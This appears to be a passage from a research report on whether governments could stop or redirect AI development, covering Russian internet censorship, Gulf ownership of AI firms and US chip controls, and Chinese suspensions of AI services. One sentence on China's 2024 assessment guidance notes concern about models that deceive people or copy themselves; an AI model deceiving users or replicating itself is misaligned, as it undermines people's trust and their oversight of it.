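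Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, studied the devices by sending test traffic between home connections in three Russian cities and their own servers abroad. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it usually sends the website's name unencrypted first. The devices read this name and can drop or slow the connection, so they can still identify a website that keeps switching between Amazon's addresses. They also recognize a newer type of web connection by a pattern in its first message.

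The team then probed about four million internet addresses in Russia from abroad and found over a million, in 650 networks, behind at least one device. About 70% of these were within two network steps of a device. Because the devices are close to users and Roskomnadzor controls them directly, the agency can block something across the country without waiting for thousands of private companies to act. However, the researchers found several ways around the system, and servers they rented in Russian data centres met little or no censorship.

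The devices filtered about 80% of traffic in 2023 and now filter nearly all of it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. It also reports plans to expand their capacity to 954 terabits per second by 2030, for about $200 million. Ignoring the rules has also become harder for providers. Roskomnadzor tests whether their traffic passes through the devices, and courts fined the provider in every case with a known verdict, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

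This large gain in infrastructural power took Russia about three years. Roskomnadzor first used the devices in March 2021, to slow Twitter. It blocked Facebook and Instagram soon after the invasion of Ukraine, but left YouTube, which was much more popular, alone until the summer of 2024. That summer a senior member of parliament announced that YouTube would slow by up to 70%, while other officials blamed Google for neglecting its equipment in Russia. By July 2025 Russians could hardly use YouTube without a VPN, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025). Many kept several VPNs in case the authorities blocked one, and on some days none of them worked.

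### Pushing people from WhatsApp and Telegram to Max

During the first Telegram ban, the state had no comparable service to offer. VK launched one, Max, in March 2025. Roskomnadzor restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram that August, and from September the government required sellers to install Max on every new phone and tablet. Roskomnadzor began restricting WhatsApp more broadly in the autumn and Telegram in February 2026. That July, the main mobile carriers stopped charging for the data that Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

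The research company Mediascope estimated how many people in Russia opened each app on an average day.

| Daily users, millions | WhatsApp | Telegram | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 82 | 68 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 70 | 74 | 42 |
| March 2026 | 30 | 72 | 62 |
| April 2026 | 30 | 50 | 68 |
| June 2026 | 24 | 35 | 69 |

The August figures come from Kommersant and the others from three reports in the business newspaper Vedomosti: *Max стал вторым по размеру аудитории мессенджером в России* (2026), *Max в апреле стал крупнейшим мессенджером по суточному охвату в России* (2026) and *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026). The December figure for WhatsApp is calculated from the decline Vedomosti reported.

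WhatsApp lost 71% of its daily users in ten months, and Telegram lost about half between December and June. People also began using Max routinely. In August 2025 only about a fifth of its monthly users opened it on a given day, which suggests that many had installed it and then ignored it. By June 2026 the share had risen to four-fifths.

Not all the data agree. The analytics service Digital Budget, which tracks Android phones, estimated that Telegram's monthly audience grew from 91 million to 114 million in the year to September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Новый app развития*. That seems high for a country of about 145 million people, many of whom use iPhones, so the service may be counting some people more than once. Mediascope's figures may be too low if its panel misses people using VPNs. Both sources found that WhatsApp shrank, but Digital Budget put the fall at 30% and found small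 gains in July and August, which one analyst attributed to people setting up workarounds. Mediascope had removed its messenger figures from its website by early October, so outsiders can no longer check the trend there.

The authorities were more determined this time. Roskomnadzor restricted Telegram even though it was still a main channel for the Kremlin and for the Russian army in Ukraine, and despite complaints from pro-war military bloggers that this helped the enemy. In March the competition authority said that advertising on restricted services was illegal but, as a concession to business, postponed penalties for advertising on Telegram until at least the end of 2026.

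Max is vulnerable because VK doesn't control the phones it runs on. Apple removed Max from the App Store on 3 June 2026 and VK's other apps on 25 June. The European Union imposed sanctions on VK on 13 July, and Google removed the apps three days later, according to TASS's *What we know about removal of Max and VK apps*. Installed copies still worked, and Android users could download Max elsewhere, but iPhone users lost notifications unless they switched to the web version. Kommersant reported that VK's shares fell to a record low when Apple acted and dropped further in July. In 2021 Apple and Google had given in to Roskomnadzor and removed a voting app made by supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. At that time they had local staff and sales to protect, but by 2026 they had far less to lose in Russia.

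Max has kept growing despite this. The company behind it claimed 90 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant, though its counts have included children under 12 and users in other countries. Critics think surveillance is part of the app's purpose. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* reports that experts said in March that the app was contacting WhatsApp and Telegram addresses and might be checking whether a phone was using a VPN. The company denied this.

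### The workers who left

Many technology workers left Russia after February 2022, but the exact number is unknown. In March 2022 an industry association told parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 had already gone and that another 70,000 to 100,000 might leave in April. In December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, put the number abroad at about 100,000, or a tenth of the staff of Russian technology companies, and said that 80% of them still worked for Russian employers.

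Both sources had reasons to shade their figures, since the association wanted government help for its members and the minister wanted to sound calm. The second wave that the association predicted for April was probably smaller than it feared. Otherwise the total would have passed the minister's figure by the spring, before the September military call-up drove out many more people.

The economist Johannes Wachs estimated how many software developers had left Russia by checking the locations that very active developers gave on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By November 2022, 11.1% of those who had been in Russia in early 2021 listed another country, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar countries in the region. Another 13.2% had hidden their location, so the true share may be higher. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed. The sample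 covers only a small elite of programmers, but these are the people an AI laboratory would most want to hire.

The government tried to keep technology workers with tax breaks, cheap mortgages and exemptions from military service. It did not ban them from leaving, though it could have stopped many of them at the airport. It may have preferred critics to leave, or feared that a ban would cause panic.

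### Russian AI and its missing chips

Russia can design processors but cannot make advanced ones. Factories in Taiwan made its Baikal and Elbrus chips, and stopped supplying them after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's own leading chipmaker, Mikron, works at around 90 nanometres, which the world's best factories reached in the early 2000s. AI companies therefore depend on Nvidia chips that they bought before the war or have obtained through middlemen since. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,100 servers built for AI to Russia in five months. Smuggling on that scale can keep an AI laboratory running, but it is an expensive and unreliable way to supply a laboratory that is trying to build frontier models.

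Sber, formerly Sberbank, and Yandex dominate the sector. Sber makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex makes YandexGPT and the voice assistant Alice. In June 2022 Yandex released an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, which it had trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. The model was respectable for its time, but two years later Meta used as many as 16,000 newer and faster chips to train its largest Llama model. In November 2025 Sber published a much bigger GigaChat model whose architecture closely followed DeepSeek's, and the Russian bank T-Bank built its models directly on Alibaba's Qwen. Russian developers are competent followers who benefit a good deal from openly released Chinese models, but no Russian model ranked among the world's leaders in 2026.

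Sber, the country's leading AI developer, helps write the policy for its own industry, and the state does not direct AI development through an independent regulator. The finance ministry has held just over half of the bank since 2020, and Sber's head, German Gref, is a former economy minister. Sber drafted much of the national AI strategy that President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019, and it has a strong incentive to ask for more money and chips. In November 2025 Putin called dependence on foreign language models unacceptable and ordered officials to set up a national task force on AI.

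If Putin wanted to halt the training of large models in Russia, he could probably do it quickly. He would need to call Gref and Yandex's managers, and their companies' computers are in a small number of known data centres. The leadership would lose some prestige and some independence from foreign software, but Russian banks and ministries could switch to Chinese open-weight models. A government whose companies were close to the lead in AI and earning large sums from it would lose much more by giving such an order, and those companies would have more patrons to argue against it.

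Russia's experience is more informative about redirection. The Kremlin could decide who owned Yandex and which messaging app came preinstalled on new phones, because both decisions depended on people and companies within its reach. It could not supply the engineers and chips the sector lacked, and its methods of gaining control contributed to the loss of both.

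## Who could stop AI development in the Gulf monarchies?

The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have controlled their main AI companies from the start, so they can change a company's direction through its board. The Kremlin, by contrast, spent years getting VKontakte and Yandex under friendly owners. But the Gulf companies depend on American chips, so the US government could also block their plans by withholding them.

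### Control by ownership

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates. Its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, also rules Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate. His brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the national security adviser and controls G42, the country's main AI company. Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment firm that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

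The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a public research centre in Abu Dhabi, best known for its open-weight Falcon models. It belongs to a government research council whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, advises the president. Tahnoon also has some influence over TII, because since January 2024 he has chaired the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. He also chairs its owner, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund with assets of roughly $900 billion.

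| Organization | Who appoints its leaders | Who funds it | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Tahnoon and the board he chairs | Abu Dhabi investors, with Microsoft and others holding minority stakes | Tahnoon or the president |
| MGX | Tahnoon and the board he chairs | Mubadala, G42 and outside investors | Tahnoon or the president |
| TII | The government research council | Abu Dhabi's government | The president, as ruler of Abu Dhabi |
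| Humain | The crown prince and the PIF | The PIF | The crown prince |

The last column is inferred from who owns each organization and who appoints its leaders, since none of the four has ever faced closure. Even Tahnoon keeps his positions only as long as his brother, the president, allows it. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, a large state holding company that Tahnoon had chaired, into a fund under the president's son, Crown Prince Khaled.

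Closing these organizations would require little infrastructural power. Their computers are in a few large data centres that buy electricity from state-controlled utilities, so officials would not have to search for the computers as Chinese officials search for Bitcoin mines. Owners can also stop work done abroad. TII trained its largest Falcon model on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, and could have ended the project by cancelling the order.

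### How G42 left China

G42 once used equipment from Huawei and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials feared that advanced technology sold to G42 could leak to China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had reportedly sold its Chinese shareholdings, and in April Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42.

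Microsoft received a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies promised a $1 billion fund for software developers. They also signed an assurance agreement, drawn up with both governments, that committed G42 to American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. The agreement reportedly required G42 to remove Chinese equipment. Enforcement fell to Microsoft, which wanted the partnership to continue. Smith later said the company could take G42 to arbitration in London and claim damages if G42 broke its promises.

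This redirection required no new law or court ruling. The public part took about five months, although American officials had started pressing for it earlier.

It is harder to say how complete G42's break with China was. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, reportedly took over a G42 technology fund that had invested in China, so some of the money may have stayed in firms he chairs. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Removing Huawei's hardware does not cut off access to Chinese models like Qwen, which anyone can download.

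The change has lasted, though. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). G42's owners had a strong reason to choose the American side, which had the better chips. The episode therefore shows that they can redirect the firm, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a real sacrifice.

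### Washington's veto over chips

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Microsoft said that month that its licences for the UAE covered the equivalent of about 82,000 older A100 chips. G42 had to follow security and compliance rules called the Regulated Technology Environment. According to TradeArabia, Peng Xiao said that G42 would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. The first chips had arrived by 8 May 2026, and Ata reported in *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips* that the US and UAE governments jointly oversaw the safeguards.

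The earlier framework agreement of May 2025 reportedly allowed far more chips, up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The number delivered is not public.

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department made access much easier. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the licence requirement for the UAE but exempts approved buyers.

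| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No | The exemption does not extend to state-owned companies |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No | They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again |
| Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries | No | They must stay on the approved list |
| MGX | Yes | The department intends to review applications favourably |
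| Other companies | Yes | They can apply for approval |

The listed American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to GDN Online. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted that Saudi Arabia did not get the same status, so Humain still needs licences.

The US Department of Commerce justified easing export controls for the UAE partly by the country's support for the American war against Iran, which began in February 2026. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

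Critics suspected another motive. In January 2025, Tahnoon and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. MGX then used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and the official overseeing export controls said he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives.

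Washington can restrict Gulf AI, but its willingness to do so is less certain because the current administration also wants Emirati money and military help. A future president could decide differently, and G42's exemption is short enough to keep the company attentive to Washington's wishes.

The veto also gives Washington more control over growth than over chips already installed. If it refused new licences, chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, although the data centres would gradually fall behind. But the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese firms gives the United States some say over how buyers use chips after delivery. A data centre may now need a licence if it starts providing substantial computing power to Chinese companies, even if the original sale was legal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The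 threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between linked sites, because the rule counts the sites' combined capacity, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

G42 may soon come under American law more directly. Emirati officials have indicated that it plans to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Tahnoon might then lose the power to close G42 or change its direction on his own. Abu Dhabi would still control the land, electricity and permits for G42's Emirati data centres, so either Abu Dhabi or the US government could stop work there.

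### Foreign clouds and foreign staff

American cloud companies could also interrupt AI work in the Gulf. G42 committed to Microsoft's cloud in 2024, and moving large systems to another provider can take months or years. In July 2025 Microsoft briefly cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft would have far more to lose by cutting off G42, so it would probably do so only if the US government insisted.

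Gulf AI companies also need foreign workers. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's residents and about two-fifths of Saudi Arabia's. The authorities can easily break up a team by canceling foreign engineers' residence permits, but they would find it much harder to make skilled people stay. War makes departures more likely, though they would slow AI development more gradually than a chip ban, and no one could order them in a single decision.

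### Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

The largest project in the region is the UAE-US AI Campus, a 26-square-kilometre site near Abu Dhabi designed for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything after that phase "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

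The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. In August an executive at Khazna, G42's data-centre company, said builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported that he expected to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year. Khazna has an interest in sounding confident, and in late October The National still described the first phase's progress as unclear. Even if it opens on time, the first 200 MW is only 4% of the planned campus.

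Electricity is an obstacle for the UAE, though a smaller one than for most countries. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025. The National reports that state-backed companies are building a solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock, due in 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres.

Iran can also stop work in Gulf data centres. In March 2026 its strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

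Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the 5 GW plan. Most of the later capacity would probably go to sites around the country, some of them underground, with air defences and backup power. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would make the data centres harder to destroy but more expensive, and it could slow the training of large models, which works best when the chips are close together.

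Saudi Arabia's plans are also much larger than its approved chip purchases. In May 2025 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. The November 2025 licence covers nearly twice that many chips, but Humain will need further approvals to complete the project.

### What would make these rulers hold back?

The rulers have made AI central to their plans for an economy less dependent on oil. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and later founded an AI university. On 2 November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC agreed with OpenAI and G42 to use AI in planning oil production (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Abu Dhabi's government and sovereign funds also signed agreements with OpenAI, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining its next financing round, worth $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI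 expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

Stopping AI development now would hurt the state's own companies and investments and damage the alliance with Washington. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reported that the UAE's head of cyber security now wants data centres protected as "sovereign assets". Saudi Arabia and the UAE both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not oblige them to limit anything.

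The rulers might change their minds about AI if it threatened their hold on power, for example by helping their opponents to organize. They would probably start by restricting what the public could use, because they would lose less that way than by closing data centres that serve American customers. They would also find it hard to refuse a request from Washington, as the Emirati AI company G42's break with China suggests.

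Cost has already forced a Gulf ruler to retreat from a favourite project. In 2017, Mohammed bin Salman announced Neom, a $500 billion development on the Red Sea coast whose centrepiece was The Line, a planned city 170 kilometres long. No court or parliament could stop it, and the state evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe who lived on the site.

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres of The Line by 2030 and to house fewer than 300,000 people there, instead of 1.5 million. The next year the Wall Street Journal reported that an internal audit had put the full cost of Neom, the development that includes The Line, at $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times Saudi Arabia's annual budget. The audit also found that some managers had deliberately manipulated the financial estimates. The Public Investment Fund cut the value of its largest development projects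 by about $8 billion at the end of 2024, and work on The Line reportedly stopped in 2025.

The retreat took years, partly because managers had reasons to hide bad news from the man who chaired the project. A ruler who can change course quickly may still do so late if his subordinates hide problems from him. Zhang found the same weakness among China's platform regulators.

In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that a much smaller Neom might become a hub for data centres, which could use seawater for cooling. AI stands to gain from Neom's failure, at least for now. AI projects could face similar cuts if oil revenue fell or foreign customers stopped renting computing power, but the timing would depend on the rulers' finances, regardless of how dangerous the models were.

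## Has China already stopped or suspended AI products?

China has suspended AI products several times, and it decides which chatbots can be released to the public. In 2026 regulators reportedly stopped issuing robotaxi licences for about three months, and new rules on humanlike chatbots led the biggest AI companies to withdraw a popular feature. These measures limited what companies could offer customers, but the companies kept training new models.

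### The approval every public chatbot needs

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Almost any public chatbot could do that. Officials call the procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company can't legally open the service until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing.

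The assessment is mainly about content. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers threats to the political order, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and the others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company has to check its training data, its model's answers and its model's refusals:

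- Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then puts a sample of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

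The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The 2024 document also told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but set no tests for these.

Companies assess their own AI models, but the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also visiting the companies to question the models directly. An employee of one company said that the company had failed its first audit without being given a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

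Even so, the CAC has accepted many services. The total was 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). By 31 October it had reached 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Another 955 apps had gone through a simpler registration with local offices because they ran on models the CAC had already accepted. The CAC's notices list only services that passed, so outsiders can't tell how many failed or how many companies gave up.

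The Interim Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The older rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes are similarly limited to online services offered to users in China, according to lawyers at Han Kun. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing anything under these rules.

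The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the authorities had approved a first group of chatbots. In the meantime, in June, Baidu announced a stronger model, Ernie 3.5. The delay kept Baidu from winning users for five months but evidently did not stop it from improving the product.

### The night the robotaxis stopped

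Baidu also runs Apollo Go, China's largest robotaxi service. Its biggest fully driverless operation in the country was in Wuhan and covered about 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there suddenly stopped in the road. Chinese media counted more than 100.

Nobody was hurt, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), but some passengers were stuck on busy main roads. One passenger reached an operator within seconds of pressing the emergency button, opened the door and walked away, FintecDaily reported. Another said that the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the news site ifeng.

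The police blamed a system fault in their first statement. An industry source suggested in the Chinese press that the cars had detected a problem and stopped as a precaution, as designers usually intend. Waymo's robotaxis did something similar in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out the traffic lights. If this explanation is right, the danger may have come from a hundred cars following a sensible rule at the same moment.

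Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that Apollo Go had stopped taking bookings anywhere in Wuhan. On 14 April officials from the industry, public security and transport ministries held a meeting and told local authorities to inspect their own road tests and correct any problems. AsiaOne's *China orders safety checks on smart vehicle road tests after robotaxi incident*, a Reuters report, linked the meeting to the Wuhan outage. CGTN described a nationwide self-inspection campaign and did not mention licences.

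Bloomberg reported the licence freeze on 29 April, in an article that The Star republished as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Its sources said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The freeze applied to "level four" vehicles, which can drive without a human ready to take over. Companies could keep running the cars they already had, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were operating normally.

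### How good is the evidence for the freeze?

All information about the freeze itself comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Many other outlets carried the story, relying on the same report. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard, and the three ministries did not answer questions. The outage, the suspension in Wuhan and the ministries' meeting are on the record.

The report is still probably right. No company denied it, and according to the same Bloomberg article, regulators had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. It is less clear whether the ministries gave a formal order in 2026. Cities issue the permits, and a city official who has just been told to look for safety problems has good reason to stop issuing new ones even without an order from Beijing.

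Pony.ai's recent growth doesn't show that the company or the cities ignored the order. The company had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June (*PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, 2026), about 500 more than three months earlier (최, *中 포니.ai 로보택시 비중 33%↑, 우버 제휴 유럽등에 4000대 투입*, 2026). But the total includes cars abroad, and some of the Chinese cars may have received permits before the freeze or may still have been waiting for them.

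### What the safety review changed

On 23 July Bloomberg, again citing anonymous sources, reported that some cities had gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. This time there was some public confirmation, because Momenta, another self-driving company, had announced a licence for trials in Shenzhen that week, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Shenzhen had also lowered its barriers to entry and was considering opening the whole city to robotaxis.

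Apollo Go took a little longer to return. Wuhan residents began filming its cars in early July, some with safety drivers inside, and by 3 August people could book rides in three districts away from the busy centre. At first, users in Caidian, one of the three, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. A city transport official had promised in early April to publish the results of the investigation, but by 5 September neither the city nor Baidu had explained the cause or said what Baidu had fixed.

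This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the review made robotaxis safer. Several new rules followed the review, but at least one was already in progress. In August the industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Beijing Youth Daily reported that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also specifies when and how a car should fall back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping, which is highly relevant to Wuhan. But the ministry had closed its consultation on the draft on 13 April, the day before the three ministries met, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026).

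Under a draft revision of the road traffic law, which went to the national legislature on 25 August, the authorities would penalize the manufacturer or importer if a car breaks the law while driving itself, according to 曹 and 宋 (2026), in *自动驾驶L3级权责划定，生产一致性大排查启动！专家：车企再玩文字游戏就别卖车*. In late November the ministries issued new rules for road tests, according to *国内智能网联汽车道路测试管理细则更新 加快 L3 级自动驾驶试点落地*, a Xinhua report republished by the local site 焦作网. The rules set out companies' duties on remote monitoring, accident handling and data storage, and simplify the approval of tests.

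Of the three measures, the November rules are the most likely to reflect what officials learned from Wuhan, since a cloud fault that strands a hundred cars is a failure of remote monitoring and emergency response. None of the measures slows the industry much. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Guo Shougang, an industry ministry official, said on 22 October that self-driving was about to enter commercial rollout. The authorities paused expansion for a few months, tightened some rules and went back to promoting the technology, much as they did with high-speed rail after the Wenzhou crash.

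### Chatbot companions

The CAC's rules on humanlike AI services, issued in April 2026, came into force on 15 July. They apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. Providers must warn people who use the service too much and intervene when they detect signs of addiction, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Providers must also verify minors' identities. The rules ban content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or creates a dependence that damages real relationships.

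These rules affected a popular feature of the main Chinese chatbots, which let users create a character with a few lines of text. People made virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop stars. Tencent withdrew the feature from Yuanbao in June. Alibaba removed humanlike characters from Qwen on 10 July and other custom agents on 15 July. The same day, ByteDance shut down the feature in Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users.

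Some users objected that they were losing companions they had talked to for a long time. Doubao let users view and export their conversations until 15 October, when it would permanently delete the conversations.

The rules did not ban companion chatbots, so the companies chose to withdraw these features rather than adapt them. Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment", according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). An industry commentator told Ma and Zhang that the companies probably wanted to avoid compliance problems and spend less on a feature that earned little. The rules were probably more than a minor consideration, since three competitors dropped the same feature within about six weeks of each other, just before the deadline.

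AI companion services did not stop either. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to Business Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companion features as China tightens rules*. A separate app makes commercial sense under the new rules because ByteDance can apply age checks and addiction warnings to people who want a virtual partner, without imposing them on the far larger number who use Doubao for homework or office work. The CAC seems content with this arrangement. It counted one service that offers humanlike interaction among the 133 it accepted in September and October.

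Officials also removed individual characters. Shanghai's internet regulator said on 26 June that it had taken more than 14,000 non-compliant AI agents off platforms in the city. The company MiniMax, for example, was removing agents that helped people bet on sport. These removals resemble ordinary content moderation, and users can make new characters almost as quickly as a platform can delete them.

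### Examination days and foreign models

The shortest suspensions protect the gaokao, the university entrance exam. During the 2025 exam, which began on 7 June and lasted up to four days, Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs so that candidates could not use them to solve a test paper. Bloomberg reported that Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi switched off photo recognition during exam hours, while Doubao still accepted photographs but would not help with exam questions. The chatbots told users that the restriction was meant to keep the exam fair.

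The companies restored the functions after the exam and lost almost nothing. It is unclear whether officials ordered the shutdown or the companies agreed on it themselves. Either way, a handful of companies could remove one function nationwide at fixed hours, a far more precise restriction than any officials managed against tutors or miners. It worked because these chatbots run on the companies' own computers. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a student has already downloaded, though few candidates could smuggle a suitable computer into an exam hall.

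China has come closer to halting access to foreign models. In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant not to offer access to ChatGPT, directly or through other companies. Small businesses had been reselling access through mini-programs, which are apps that run inside WeChat, and Tencent suspended several of these apps. That August, about two weeks before the Interim Measures came into force, Apple reportedly removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese app store. Resellers in China usually reach the public through WeChat or an app store, so officials could restrict much of this reselling by instructing very few companies.

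People in China can still get around the restrictions on foreign chatbots with a VPN and a foreign account, just as traders can still reach cryptocurrency exchanges abroad. It is hard to say how much of the decline in legal access Beijing caused, because American companies have also tried to keep Chinese users out. OpenAI, for example, began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. The restrictions also benefit China commercially by protecting domestic chatbots from their strongest competitors.

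### Speed, length and cost

| Case | Trigger | Time to first effect | How long it lasted | Commercial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of public chatbots | The arrival of ChatGPT and fear of uncontrolled content | About eight months from ChatGPT's release to the final rules | Permanent | Months of delay for each new service |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan | Cars stalled in traffic | One day | About four months | Fares from hundreds of cars |
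| New robotaxi licences | The same outage | Two to four weeks | About three months | Delayed expansion |
| Custom companions | Worry about addiction and minors | Two to three months from the rules to the withdrawals | Indefinite in the main chatbots | Unknown, probably small |
| Photo functions | A national exam | Planned in advance | A few days | Almost none |
| Resale of ChatGPT | Unapproved foreign content | Under three months from ChatGPT's release | Indefinite | Small resellers' whole business |

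The authorities acted fastest when the problem was physical and visible to everyone. For AI companions, they wrote rules first and gave companies three months to prepare, though the possible harm to children was arguably more serious than a traffic jam.

Baidu bore most of the cost of the robotaxi suspension. Its Apollo Go cars in Wuhan each completed about 20 trips a day at peak, so Baidu could have lost up to 2,000 fares a day for every hundred cars off the road. Pony.ai did well in the same months. Its second-quarter robotaxi revenue was almost eight times that of a year earlier, though only $12.1 million, and it kept its plan to have more than 3,500 cars by the end of the year.

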